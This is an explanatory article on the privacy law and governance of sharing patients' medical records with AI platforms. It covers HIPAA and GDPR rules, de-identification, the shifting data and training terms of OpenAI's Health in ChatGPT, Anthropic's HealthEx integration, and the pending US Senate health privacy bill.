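# Sharing patients' medical records with AI platforms: privacy, consent and governance in care, record exchange and clinical trial recruitment

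## How medical records are held and protected, and how an AI system gets them

Sharing medical records with AI platforms means giving an AI system access to the charts that doctors, hospitals and insurers keep on patients. A chatbot may use a chart to explain a test result to the patient. A hospital's assistant may summarize one before a visit, and other software reads thousands of them to find people who could join a clinical trial. Companies also want records to train new models. Disputes mostly concern who controls the data, what the patient agreed to, which uses the law allows and who oversees its use. In the United States, the answers depend heavily on how the record reached the AI system, because the main health privacy law applies only to certain kinds of institution.

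### What a record contains and how it moves

A medical record includes diagnoses, prescriptions, allergies, test results, scans, bills and the notes that doctors and nurses write. Most of it is now kept in an electronic health record (EHR), a digital chart that runs on software from a supplier such as Epic, one of the largest in the United States. The notes are often the most revealing part, because a doctor may write about a patient's drinking, marriage or job. Language models can read this free text, which older software could store but not do much with.

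Each provider keeps its own chart. Someone who has moved a few times may have records at two family practices, three hospitals, a pharmacy chain and a therapist's office, and none of them has the whole history. The United States has no national patient number, so software matches charts by comparing names, birth dates and addresses. England gives every patient an NHS number, but general practices and hospitals there still keep separate records.

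The simplest way for patients to get records out of these separate stores is the patient portal, a website or app where they log in to read their results and can usually download them. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a technical standard that lets another app fetch the records. The patient picks an app, logs in with the portal password and approves a list of what the app may read. The hospital's system then issues a digital key, which the app uses to request items by type, such as lab results or prescriptions, through the hospital's application programming interface (API). CMS (2020), the agency that runs Medicare, described the federal rule that set requirements for these APIs and a standard set of data for exchange. The set covers clinical notes, allergies, medications and the demographic details that help with matching. CMS's material on patient access notes that an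 API can also serve another provider's EHR.

Providers also exchange documents directly, without the patient having to do anything. A clinic's EHR sends a query through a network with the patient's details and a reason for the request, and other systems on the network look for a match and send back what they have. These systems largely take the stated reason on trust, which is the weakness behind Epic's lawsuit against the network company Health Gorilla. ASTP/ONC's *Data Liquidity, Affordability, and Access* (2026), a fact sheet from the federal health technology office, reports that the total number of documents exchanged through TEFCA, the government-backed framework that links US networks, rose from about 10 million before 2025 to 464 million by the end of that year.

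### HIPAA: who must comply, and what needs permission

The American law is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. Its core is a regulation, the Privacy Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote after Congress missed its own deadline for passing a privacy statute. HIPAA binds three kinds of "covered entities": health plans, clearinghouses (firms that convert billing data between formats), and providers who send certain standard transactions, such as insurance claims, electronically. A doctor who takes only cash and never files a claim can fall outside HIPAA.

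HIPAA also covers business associates, the contractors that handle patient data for a covered entity. A hospital that hires one must sign a contract that sets written safeguards and does not permit any use the Privacy Rule would forbid. The law does not apply beyond covered entities and their business associates. *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone*, an article from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, gives the example of a list of prescriptions, which HIPAA protects at the pharmacy but not in the discount app where the customer looked for a coupon.

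Covered entities can generally use and share patient records without asking the patient for treatment, payment or health care operations. Treatment includes consultations and referrals between providers, so a hospital may send a chart to a specialist elsewhere. Payment covers billing and insurance claims. Health care operations is a broader category, in which HHS includes quality improvement, staff evaluation, audits, business planning, general administration and de-identifying records. A hospital may still choose to ask for consent to any of these uses.

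People who write about health data often distinguish primary use, which is caring for the patient a record describes, from secondary use, which is everything else, including research and training AI. HIPAA's permission rules don't follow this distinction, because many health care operations are secondary uses and need no permission.

The "minimum necessary" rule also limits how much information is shared. A covered entity must make reasonable efforts to use, disclose and request only what the purpose needs, and it may not hand over an entire record unless it can justify the whole record as the amount reasonably needed. Hospitals must therefore have policies that restrict staff to the parts of the chart their jobs require. There is a big exception for treatment. The limit does not apply when a provider requests records to treat someone, or when another provider sends them for that purpose.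 Doctors have good reasons to want the full record, since an important fact may be in a ten-year-old note. But the exception, as HHS words it, covers disclosures to providers and requests by them. An AI contractor is not usually a provider, so a hospital that gives one complete charts probably needs a separate justification.

Any use or disclosure outside the permitted purposes requires an authorization, a signed document in plain language that names the information, who will disclose it, who will receive it and when the permission expires. The patient can revoke it in writing, and a hospital generally cannot make treatment depend on signing it. Psychotherapy notes need an authorization for most purposes, including treatment. Research has its own exceptions, including a waiver from an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that approves research on people. Mass General Brigham's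 work with RECTIFIER, an AI tool that screens charts for trial participants, falls under the research rules.

Patients have few ways to see these disclosures. They can request a list covering the past six years, but it leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and operations, so it will not normally show that a hospital passed a chart to an AI vendor. They can ask a hospital to restrict such sharing, but the hospital can generally refuse. HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces HIPAA. HHS's published figures, last adjusted for 2022, put civil penalties at $127 to $63,973 per violation, with a yearly cap of up to $1,919,173 for repeated violations of one requirement. Selling identifiable records can bring up to ten years in prison. Patients can complain to the office, but HIPAA gives them no right to sue.

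### The right of access

Patients also have a right to obtain their own records, which is how consumer AI products get them. The right covers the medical and billing records that providers and insurers use to make decisions about a person. J. J. Keller's *§164.524 Access of individuals to protected health information* (2026) reproduces the current text, which excludes psychotherapy notes and material for legal proceedings. An exception for some laboratory results ended on October 6, 2014, according to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, although HHS's summary of the rule still lists it.

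A patient can have their record sent to an app of their choice. Under HHS's guidance on health apps, the hospital generally cannot refuse because it distrusts the app, even if the app will share the data for research or store it unencrypted. Once the record reaches an app that is neither a covered entity nor a business associate, HIPAA no longer applies to that copy, and the hospital is not liable for what happens to it. One argument for this arrangement is that a hospital with a veto over apps could use it to keep patients' records to itself. However, the arrangement leaves patients to judge an app's security and honesty alone.

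HHS has just strengthened patients' right to get their records. According to Hellman (2026), *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*, a law firm's summary of the new rule, providers and insurers will have 15 days to answer a request, down from 30, with one extension of up to 30 days. They must deliver an electronic copy through a personal health app when they can readily do so, and they cannot charge for it. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress from its audit office, gives January 19, 2027 as the effective date, but compliance becomes mandatory only on July 19, 2027, so the 30-day limit stands until then.

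### De-identified data

HIPAA's restrictions fall away once a record no longer identifies anyone, and the Privacy Rule accepts two ways of getting there.

Safe harbor requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient and to relatives, employers and household members, including names, phone numbers, record numbers and full-face photographs. The hospital cuts dates to the year, groups all ages of 90 and over, and keeps at most the first three digits of a ZIP code, and only where the area they cover has more than 20,000 residents. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS's guidance on de-identification applies the date rule to lab tests, so monthly blood results keep only the year. Identifiers in free text must also be removed.

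Expert determination relies on a person's judgment instead of a checklist. Someone with statistical or scientific experience must find only a "very small" risk that the expected recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. HHS sets no numerical threshold and requires no particular degree. The expert can keep exact dates if the overall risk stays low, so this method suits studies of how an illness develops over months.

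A stranger who has the file could identify a patient by linking the record to a second source, such as a voter roll, that lists the same details with names. This requires a combination of details unique to that patient and a way to match the two sources. HHS cites estimates that year of birth, sex and a three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04 percent of US residents, while full birth date, sex and a five-digit ZIP code single out more than half. To lower the risk, an expert can delete values, replace them with broader ones (an age band for an exact age) or alter them slightly.

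HHS acknowledges that some risk of re-identification remains after either de-identification method. Still, the Privacy Rule does not restrict the use of de-identified data or require recipients to sign any agreement, including one not to re-identify patients. Researchers have tested how safe this is through re-identification experiments.

### The European and British scheme

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the EU since 2018, and the UK kept it in largely the same form after Brexit. It covers nearly anyone who handles personal data, except individuals doing so in their private lives. The organization that decides why and how to use the data is the controller. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf and must follow its instructions. A hospital that hires an AI company is typically the controller and the company its processor, much like a covered entity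 and its business associate. A processor that starts using the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and takes on all of a controller's duties.

The GDPR treats health data as a "special category" and prohibits their use unless an exception applies. A controller therefore needs both a legal basis, as for any personal data, and one of these exceptions. A public hospital will usually cite its public task as the legal basis and the provision of health care as the exception. A separate exception covers research and requires safeguards.

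Consent is an option for both, but hospitals seldom rely on it. The GDPR requires that people give consent freely, and a patient who needs an operation is hardly free to refuse. People can also withdraw consent at any time, but a hospital has a legal duty to keep records. Patients still have the right to be told how the hospital uses their data, to get a copy and, where the basis is a public task, to object. England also has a common-law duty of confidentiality, under which doctors usually treat consent to sharing within a patient's own care as implied. British arguments about whether patients "consented" are often about that duty, not the GDPR.

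The GDPR's version of the minimum necessary rule, data minimization, has no exemption for treatment. The two laws differ more on coded data. Under the GDPR, pseudonymised data, which are records whose identifiers have been replaced with a reversible code, remain personal data for anyone who can reverse the code. The EU's highest court held in September 2025 that they may not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic means of reversing it. HIPAA lets a hospital put a re-identification code on de-identified records, provided it does not derive the code from patient information and keeps the mechanism secret. A coded file on a hospital's own server can therefore fall outside HIPAA in the United States, while the same file at a hospital in the EU would be fully subject to the GDPR.

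### Three routes to an AI system

Patients can share their records themselves by pasting in a result, uploading a file or connecting a portal through FHIR, as people do with OpenAI's Health in ChatGPT. The company's terms then determine what the patient has agreed to. HIPAA can still apply if the hospital, or someone acting on its behalf, supplied the app, because the developer is then a business associate. HIPAA can therefore apply to a company's chatbot for some users and not others.

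A hospital can also connect its own records to an AI company under contract. The hospital usually doesn't need patients' permission, because the work counts as treatment or health care operations under HIPAA. The contract sets many of the limits on how the company may use the records, and patients rarely see it. The company, as a business associate, may de-identify records only if the contract authorizes it. With that permission, it may be able to turn charts it received to serve one hospital into data that HIPAA no longer restricts.

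The last route is through an exchange network or a public body. An app or company connected to an exchange network can request records from providers it has never dealt with, if it states an accepted purpose. In England and the EU, public bodies can supply records from whole populations to researchers and AI developers. People in those datasets may be able to opt out, but usually no one asks for their individual consent.

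### One blood test, four copies

On March 3, 2026, a hospital measures a hypothetical 52-year-old patient's hemoglobin A1c, an indicator of her blood sugar over recent months. The result is 8.1 percent, well into the diabetic range.

The hospital's copy of the test result is the simplest case because HIPAA binds the hospital as a covered entity. The hospital may show the result to the patient's doctors, bill for the test and include the result in a quality review without asking her. It must give her a copy on request, and it needs her authorization to sell the result with her name attached.

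If the hospital also pays an AI company to summarize charts, the company is a business associate, so HIPAA applies to its copy of the records. Its contract with the hospital further limits how it may use them. The company can use a patient's result to draft a summary for her doctor, but having the data on its servers does not entitle it to train a product for other customers on her identifiable result.

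She then connects her portal to a consumer chatbot and asks what 8.1 means. HIPAA does not apply to the chatbot company's copy of her records. The company has to honor its own privacy promises, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against firms that deceive consumers. According to the Petrie-Flom Center, the FTC fined the discount service GoodRx $1.5 million in 2023 for sharing users' prescription and health information with Facebook and Google after promising not to. Washington and Nevada also have consumer health privacy laws. In other states, she may have little protection beyond the terms she clicked through. Deleting her chatbot account would not affect the hospital's copy.

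Finally, the hospital removes her name and record number under safe harbor, changes March 3, 2026 to 2026, shortens her ZIP code and sells the row to a data company along with a million others. Her age and the 8.1 stay in. The Privacy Rule does not limit what the buyer does with this copy, and she has no right under it to see the row or take it back. HIPAA would apply again if the hospital worked out whose row it was, but not if the buyer did, unless the buyer was itself a covered entity or business associate. For any other buyer, only a contract with the hospital, if one exists, might forbid trying to identify her.

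In Germany or England, the hospital would be the controller of its copy and the AI contractor its processor. The chatbot company would be a separate controller and would most likely need the patient's explicit consent. The sold row would be harder to classify. It falls outside the GDPR only if no one is reasonably likely to identify her from it, so it could be personal data in the hands of a buyer who holds other data about her.

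## Health in ChatGPT: patients connecting their own records to a chatbot

Health in ChatGPT is a feature that lets people in the United States connect their medical records to OpenAI's chatbot and ask questions about them. OpenAI announced it in January 2026 for a small group of testers and opened it to US users on July 23. Users can ask ChatGPT to explain a test result, compare it with earlier ones or draft questions for a doctor. OpenAI says the feature is not for diagnosis or treatment. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

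OpenAI has changed the feature's rules three times since January. In July it began letting ordinary conversations use the records. In September it stopped asking new users for permission each time. In November it dropped a promise not to train its models on conversations that use the records. Anyone who decided to connect their records after reading the January announcement agreed to rules quite different from the current ones.

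### One lab result, from the portal to a reply

To connect her records today, the hypothetical patient whose hemoglobin A1c was 8.1 percent would open the Health tab, search for her hospital, sign in with her portal password and approve the sharing. OpenAI's current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, lists sources including supported US provider portals, the primary care chain One Medical, the lab-testing company Function Health, and the health data stores on iPhones and Android phones. Hospitals that use Epic or Oracle Health software are among the supported providers. She has to sign in to each provider separately, which network-wide retrieval under TEFCA is supposed to make unnecessary.

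Someone then has to fetch the result from the hospital. In the January version, b.well did this, a company that maintains connections to US providers' systems. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, the help page for that version, warned that the data could include anything in a person's record. b.well also kept its own copy, since OpenAI told users that disconnecting would delete their records from b.well. OpenAI does not name b.well in its July launch post or on its current help page, so a patient who reads only those cannot tell whether another company still handles her records.

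The sync takes a few minutes, or longer for a long history, and OpenAI then stores the 8.1 result on its own systems. OpenAI encrypts all chats in storage and in transit and adds further encryption for connected health data. This helps if someone steals the stored files, but it doesn't keep the data from OpenAI, whose systems have to decrypt the result before a model can read it.

ChatGPT next shows her a list of conditions, medications and family history to check, and she adds type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT saves the entry in a profile inside the app but cannot change the hospital's chart.

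Now she asks for a dinner recipe. In July, ChatGPT would by default have asked before using her records, and she could have allowed it once or always. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record a change on September 14. New connections now follow the user's general setting for plugins. If she has never changed that setting, ChatGPT uses her health data without asking whenever it seems relevant, so her A1c can influence the recipe. ChatGPT still has extra checks for sensitive actions, such as emailing a friend a training plan based on her data. She can switch back to "Always ask" in the settings, but only if she knows the option is there.

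The reply might mention her blood sugar, and the conversation is saved in her chat history. If memory is on, ChatGPT may also save a note, perhaps that she is trying to lower her A1c, and use it in later chats. OpenAI says it creates memories only from conversations, not directly from synced records. This protects her less than it seems to, because a conversation about a lab result will often include the result.

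### What disconnecting deletes

If she later removes the hospital account, OpenAI says it deletes the data synced from that source within 30 days, but by then her result will exist in several places.

| Copy of the result | What happens when she disconnects |
|---|---|
| The hospital's chart | Stays, and HIPAA still applies to it |
| b.well's copy, in the January version | b.well deletes it, according to OpenAI, which gave no deadline |
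| The synced record at OpenAI | OpenAI deletes it within 30 days |
| The diabetes entry she added to her profile | OpenAI does not say |
| Messages and replies that mention the result | Stay until she deletes those conversations |
| A memory saved from a conversation | Stays until she deletes it |
| An email or document ChatGPT sent for her | Stays with whoever received it |

She therefore also has to go through her chat history, and since July the relevant chats could be on any topic, such as dinner. OpenAI warns in its instructions on memory that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and that the company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

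A user can avoid some of this by asking in a temporary chat, which does not appear in the chat history or create memories. According to OpenAI's guide to consumer data, the company does not use these chats to improve its models while they remain temporary. The user would need to choose a personalized temporary chat at the start, because ordinary temporary chats cannot use plugins.

### When a court orders a company to keep deleted chats

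A court order has already forced OpenAI to keep chats it had promised to delete. *The New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued in 2025 that users might be deleting chats that would serve as evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered temporary chats and chats deleted by users of the Free, Plus and Pro plans, but did not cover Enterprise customers. OpenAI objected that this broke its commitments to users, and a district judge rejected the objection in June. The duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had saved under the order.

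The 2025 order did not involve connected medical records, because the feature did not exist yet. But if a patient had pasted her lab result into ChatGPT that summer and then deleted the chat, OpenAI would have had to keep ChatGPT's reply. A similar order today would cover replies that quote connected records. It might not cover the synced records themselves, because the 2025 order applied to what ChatGPT wrote, not the data it drew on.

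OpenAI fought the order, to its credit. But a court can override its 30-day deletion promise, and OpenAI reserves the right to use and disclose health data to meet legal obligations. Hospitals can receive preservation orders too, but that matters less to patients because hospitals don't offer to delete their charts.

### From a separate space to every conversation

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described the January design as a separate space for health, with its own chats, files and memories. In that space, ChatGPT could use context from a user's other chats, such as a recent move, but no information from the health space went into other chats. Someone who asked a health question in an ordinary chat would see a suggestion to move to the health space.

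In its July post, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reported that more than 70 percent of health conversations among people with access took place outside the dedicated space. It argued that health questions come up during other tasks, such as planning meals around a food allergy, and that the separate space added an unnecessary step. A member of OpenAI's health team told reporters that people find it hard to separate their health from the rest of their lives, according to Fierce Healthcare. OpenAI therefore changed the design so that users can connect their records once and have ChatGPT draw on them in any conversation. Testers' old chats remain in a project that keeps the original separation.

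The 70 percent figure is good evidence that the separate space was inconvenient, but weaker evidence that people wanted their medical records available everywhere. Someone who asks about a sore knee in an ordinary chat may be in a hurry or may not want the chart involved, and would count toward the figure either way. The separate space also let patients know where their health information was, an advantage that convenience can't replace.

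OpenAI gave a similar reason for the September change to permissions, saying that more than 70 percent of Health users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use their data without asking each time. The new default applies only to new connections, so existing users kept their choice, but new users who would prefer to be asked now have to find the setting.

On November 19, OpenAI extended the feature to Android phones, its desktop app and "dots", the agents it introduced in September. A dot runs continuously on its own cloud computer and works on a user's goals between conversations, using the apps the user has connected. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*, reported that dots can use connected health data to offer reminders and suggestions. Austria (2026), in *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work*, adds that these include reminders about preventive care. A dot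 could, for example, remind the patient with the high A1c that she is due for another test, without being asked.

This changes what her permission covers. In July she approved the use of her record for a question she had just typed, but with a dot she approves in advance an agent that may consult her record at times she doesn't choose and contact her about it. Since late October, some US subscribers have been able to exchange texts with their dot, and OpenAI sends those texts through a messaging firm called Linq. The dot uses the same memory and plugins over text as it does in the app, so a health reminder could plausibly pass through Linq too.

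### Training, advertising and memory

In the July post, OpenAI said that it did not use connected records, or conversations that drew on them, to train its foundation models or target ads, "regardless of the model-training setting" a user had chosen. Its *Health in ChatGPT* page still made the same promise in early November.

In its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on November 19, OpenAI still promises not to train on the synced data. But it may now use conversations that refer to that data, and content derived from it, to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. OpenAI says the purpose is to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant". Users who object can turn off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting.

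OpenAI does not train on the A1c result of 8.1 percent that arrived from the hospital. But if the patient asks about it and ChatGPT replies that 8.1 percent is above the usual target, OpenAI may train on that exchange, including the number, unless she has turned off the setting that allows it. Deleting the chat later would remove the text but would not undo any training that had already happened.

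Before November 19, people had been told that their settings made no difference, and OpenAI does not say in the notice whether the new rule applies to conversations from that period. It also does not commit to telling everyone about changes like this one, saying only that it "may" send an email or notification when a change is material.

The promise about advertising narrowed as well. The July version covered conversations that used the records, while the November version covers only the synced data. This change does not show that OpenAI uses those conversations to target ads. When the company announced its first ad tests in January 2026, it said it would keep ads away from sensitive topics such as health. The same month, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to OpenAI and other chatbot companies out of concern that a company could keep ads out of a health conversation and still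 use what it learned there to choose later ads. The July wording would have ruled this out for conversations that used connected records, but the November wording does not.

The January version kept health memories inside the separate space. Since July, a memory from a health conversation can affect replies anywhere in ChatGPT, unless the user sets up a project whose memories stay within it. According to the November notice, users can also choose whether OpenAI trains on their memories, so the model-improvement setting now affects these too.

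### The objection, and the replies to it

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group in Washington, objected to the feature because a medical record loses HIPAA's protection when a patient shares it with ChatGPT, and OpenAI is then bound mainly by its own promises, which it can change. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, has made the same argument. In 2018, he and Michelle Mello argued in *JAMA* that HIPAA leaves a growing share of health information unprotected because its coverage depends on who holds the information.

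HIPAA does not apply to the consumer product, as OpenAI acknowledges. The company offers no business associate agreement for it and directs hospitals to a separate service, ChatGPT for Healthcare. Patients therefore rely on the company's notice, the Federal Trade Commission and, in two states, a consumer health privacy law. A pending bill, the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, would add federal rules for such data.

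In practice, patients who connect their records lose control over new uses of their data. A hospital would need a patient's signed authorization for such a use, while OpenAI can simply revise its privacy notice. Under the current notice, OpenAI may also disclose data to vendors, in a business transaction such as a merger, or when it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms.

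When the privacy group warned in January that the terms could change, OpenAI had not yet changed them. Within ten months it had replaced the separate space, the default permission prompt and the unconditional promise about training. OpenAI gave a reason for each change and a setting to opt out of it, and it still says that it does not sell users' data. But if a patient connected her records in August and never looked at the settings again, her conversations about her diagnosis could now be in OpenAI's training data. She would have agreed to this only by continuing to use the product.

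OpenAI's main reply is that patients would otherwise have to make sense of scattered information alone. Ashley Alexander, its vice president of health products, told reporters that many people lack timely care and that the average American doctor's appointment lasts less than 15 minutes. Many patients ask ChatGPT about their health anyway. Connecting a portal saves them from copying out results by hand and lets ChatGPT consider their medications and earlier tests. OpenAI says people choose which accounts to connect and can remove them at any time. It also says that b.well follows the highest industry standards for privacy and security.

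Another argument for letting patients connect their records rests on their rights and doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI. The records are about the patient, and once she has obtained them through her right of access, she can show them to a relative or post them online. A rule that stopped her from giving them to a chatbot would protect her by taking away a choice. OpenAI quotes an early user with several overlapping conditions who said ChatGPT had turned scattered surgery notes and scans into a clear timeline to share with a physical therapist.

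I find this argument convincing about access, but it is much less relevant to what the recipient may do with the records afterward. A law could let patients send records to any app they choose and still require the app to ask again before it trains on them. The critics' strongest point is about changes made after the patient has agreed, and a right to share does not address those.

In a poll that the health research group KFF published in March 2026, about three-quarters of American adults said they were concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools. Yet about four in ten of those who had used AI for health advice had uploaded personal medical information. Even people who are sincerely worried may decide that an answer is worth the risk when they have a confusing test result and a three-week wait for an appointment.

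People also dispute whether the answers are good enough to justify that trade. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI on July 22, the day before the wide launch. According to Austria, Winters asked ChatGPT about symptoms for weeks before he had a massive pulmonary embolism in July 2025, and he alleges that it described a new tenderness as not dangerous. The suit asks the court to halt OpenAI's health products until independent auditors have examined them. Winters used an older version with no records connected, so his case is not direct evidence about the current product. Alexander responded that treating chatbots as the only factor in medical decisions is an oversimplification, and said that in OpenAI's evaluations its latest GPT-5 models sent people to emergency care in more than 99 percent of the cases where they should have.

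Connected records should help with such questions, but Austria points out that suggestions can sound complete when the records behind them are not. A patient may have connected records from only one of her three hospitals, and OpenAI warns that a medication may stay on the list after she has stopped taking it. A confident answer based on incomplete records could be harder to doubt than a general one because it cites her own results.

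### Claude with HealthEx

Anthropic announced a similar feature for its chatbot Claude in January 2026, a few days after OpenAI. US subscribers to its paid Pro and Max plans could connect their records through HealthEx, a company that gathers a patient's records from different providers, roughly as b.well did for OpenAI. Users must opt in and can edit or withdraw Claude's access, and Anthropic says it does not train models on their health data.

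The main technical difference is where the records are stored. OpenAI syncs a copy to its own systems in advance. Claude connects to HealthEx and requests items when a conversation needs them, so the full record can stay with HealthEx. This should leave less data at the AI company that could be stolen or obtained by court order. It does little to protect the parts Claude does fetch, which become part of the conversation.

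As with ChatGPT, HIPAA does not cover a consumer's Claude account, and Anthropic can revise its terms as OpenAI did. Anthropic's promise not to train on health data also depends on what that term covers. If it covers only the records that HealthEx supplies, Anthropic could keep the promise and still train on a chat in which Claude explains them. OpenAI drew this distinction between records and chats in November.

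## The Health Information Privacy Reform Act: a US bill for health data that HIPAA does not cover

HIPAA protects a patient's records at the hospital, but once she connects them to a consumer chatbot, a few general laws protect them there instead. The Health Information Privacy Reform Act (HIPRA, S. 3097), a Senate bill, would add federal health privacy rules for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican and physician who chairs the Senate health committee, introduced it in November 2025. The committee approved a rewritten version by 22 votes to 0 on July 30, 2026, but the bill has not become law.

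### What binds a consumer AI company now

The broadest federal rule is the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which the FTC enforces mostly by holding companies to their voluntary promises. If a company's notice openly allows training on health conversations, the training is hard to call deceptive.

Changing a privacy promise after collecting the data is riskier. In 2004 the FTC settled with Gateway Learning, the company behind Hooked on Phonics, which had rewritten its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data it had collected under the old ones. If OpenAI applied its November notice to conversations from August, the FTC could object on the same grounds.

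The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule also requires companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records to notify users and the FTC after a breach. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Final Changes to Health Breach Notification Rule*, a law firm's summary of the latest amendments, the rule now covers health information derived from people's use of apps, and the FTC wants "breach" to include a company's own unauthorized disclosures as well as hacks. The FTC used this rule to get the $1.5 million fine from GoodRx in 2023. It generally can't fine a company for a first act of deception, but it can for breaking a rule, and GoodRx had not notified users of its disclosures. The rule has little to do with AI training, since it requires notice of unauthorized disclosures and does not limit a company's internal use of the data.

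Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent before a company collects more health data than it needs for the service a person requested, and a signed authorization before it sells any. A company must also get consent before using the data for a purpose it has not disclosed, so a Washington patient could argue that OpenAI needed her consent before training on her August chats. She could also sue under the state's consumer protection law, according to *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* (Budhraja, 2026), a post from a health data vendor. Nevada's similar law does not let individuals sue. Inside Privacy, a blog from the law firm Covington & Burling, calls the overall arrangement a patchwork, and most Americans live in states without such a law.

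Thomas Keane, who heads HHS's health technology office, said at a Senate hearing in March 2026 that he did not think the department could regulate data that patients had agreed to release. Cassidy had asked him whether HHS needed new powers to deal with personal data that people put into AI tools, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers raise questions about security of health data shared with AI tools*.

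The FTC is using its existing powers. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed it was investigating both companies for possible consumer protection violations. The FTC reportedly subpoenaed documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The request for privacy policies could extend to health data, but the FTC has not accused either company of misusing medical records.

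### Which data and companies the bill covers

Unlike HIPAA, whose coverage depends on who holds the information, S. 3097 would base coverage mainly on what the information is. The original text, the U.S. Senate's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2025), defines "applicable health information" as information that identifies a person, or reasonably could, and relates to their health, care or payment for care, whether or not a doctor or insurer ever had it.

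OpenAI now makes the hypothetical patient with the A1c of 8.1 percent a stronger promise about the result it synced from her hospital than about conversations that mention it. Under the bill's definition, both would be health information, and so would the type 2 diabetes entry she typed into her profile. The committee's version also covers precise location data that suggests someone was trying to get care, such as a record that a phone spent an hour inside an addiction clinic.

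The bill would apply to any "regulated entity", meaning a person or company that decides why and how to process the information. This closely matches the GDPR's definition of a data controller, and the bill's "service provider" resembles a processor. Hospitals, insurers and their business associates would stay under HIPAA instead. The bill also excludes government bodies and contractors that handle data for them.

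### What companies would have to do

The bill would bar companies from collecting, using or keeping health information beyond what is reasonably necessary, with exceptions for legal compliance, fraud prevention and some research, according to Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the bill's two versions. Companies would need written authorization, which the person could revoke, to sell, license or transfer the information or use it for marketing. People could also see and correct their data, move it to another service, and have it deleted within 30 days of asking.

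The deletion right would help the patient who disconnects her hospital account, since OpenAI promises to delete only the synced record. A single request under the bill should also cover her old chats, memories and profile entry, subject to any exceptions HHS writes. Deletion probably wouldn't undo training that had already happened.

It is less clear whether the bill would have stopped OpenAI's November change on training. A company that trains its own model on its users' chats has not obviously sold or transferred anything, so the authorization requirement may not apply. HHS would have to write rules on which uses need no authorization, and those uses must fit the person's "reasonable expectations". Someone who connected her records in August, when OpenAI promised not to train on those conversations, could reasonably expect it not to, but a new user who had read the November notice would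 have less reason to expect that.

Digital Health Insights' *What's next for the Senate bill* (2026) reports that a hospital sending records to an app could also require the app to accept, in writing, terms of use that the patient had specified, but could not use this requirement as an excuse to withhold the records. A patient could in principle bind the app by writing "no training" into her request, but the app and the portal design the screens she uses, and these may not include a box for her own terms.

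### The rule on data for AI models

HHS, working with its health technology office and the Food and Drug Administration, would have one year to issue binding rules on how the minimum necessary standard applies to AI. The reported text, as Budhraja quotes it, covers information used to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" a model. HHS would have to review the rules at least every three years.

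"Operate" may be the most important of those verbs. A rule about training alone would not affect a chatbot that reads a whole chart to suggest a dinner recipe. Because the bill includes "operate", HHS could require a company to give the model the A1c result and the food allergies but not a note about the patient's marriage. Such a rule would probably be easier to apply to Claude, which requests data from HealthEx on demand, than to ChatGPT, which copies the record in advance.

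The minimum necessary standard is harder to apply to training, because it limits data to what a purpose requires, and a developer can always say that more data would improve the model. HHS would have to decide how specific the purpose must be and whether to keep HIPAA's exemptions. HIPAA does not apply the standard when a patient has signed an authorization, and if the new rules copied that exemption, a company could avoid the limit by getting one more signature from the patient.

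The AI rules would also apply to records covered by HIPAA, because the AI section names protected health information, HIPAA's term for those records, alongside the new category. A hospital that gives an AI contractor complete charts would therefore have to follow the rules. Gary Hsuanyu Liu, a legal scholar writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, concludes that the bill would change nothing for hospitals, which is true of most of it but not of the AI section.

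### What the committee changed

Bills often change little in committee, but this one came out as a substantially new text.

| Subject | Introduced, November 2025 | Reported, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main privacy rules | None | 18 months after enactment |
| Collecting and keeping data | HHS to write minimum necessary rules | Limits in the bill, with exceptions |
| Written authorization | HHS to decide when companies need it | Required for sale, licensing, transfer and marketing |
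| Giving data to government | No specific ban | Banned without legal process |
| De-identification | At least as strict as HIPAA, with a contract not to re-identify | At least expert determination, with a direct ban on re-identifying |
| AI and minimum necessary | Guidance within a year | Binding rules within a year |
| Telling users that HIPAA does not apply | Required | Removed |
| Study of paying patients for research data | Required | Removed |

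For data the bill covers, safe harbor, the checklist method of de-identification, would no longer be enough by itself. This is a sensible change, because researchers have re-identified people from limited details. HIPAA would still let a hospital use safe harbor. Liu reads the bill's ban on re-identification as covering anyone who receives data stripped of names, which should include the company that bought the row containing the patient's A1c.

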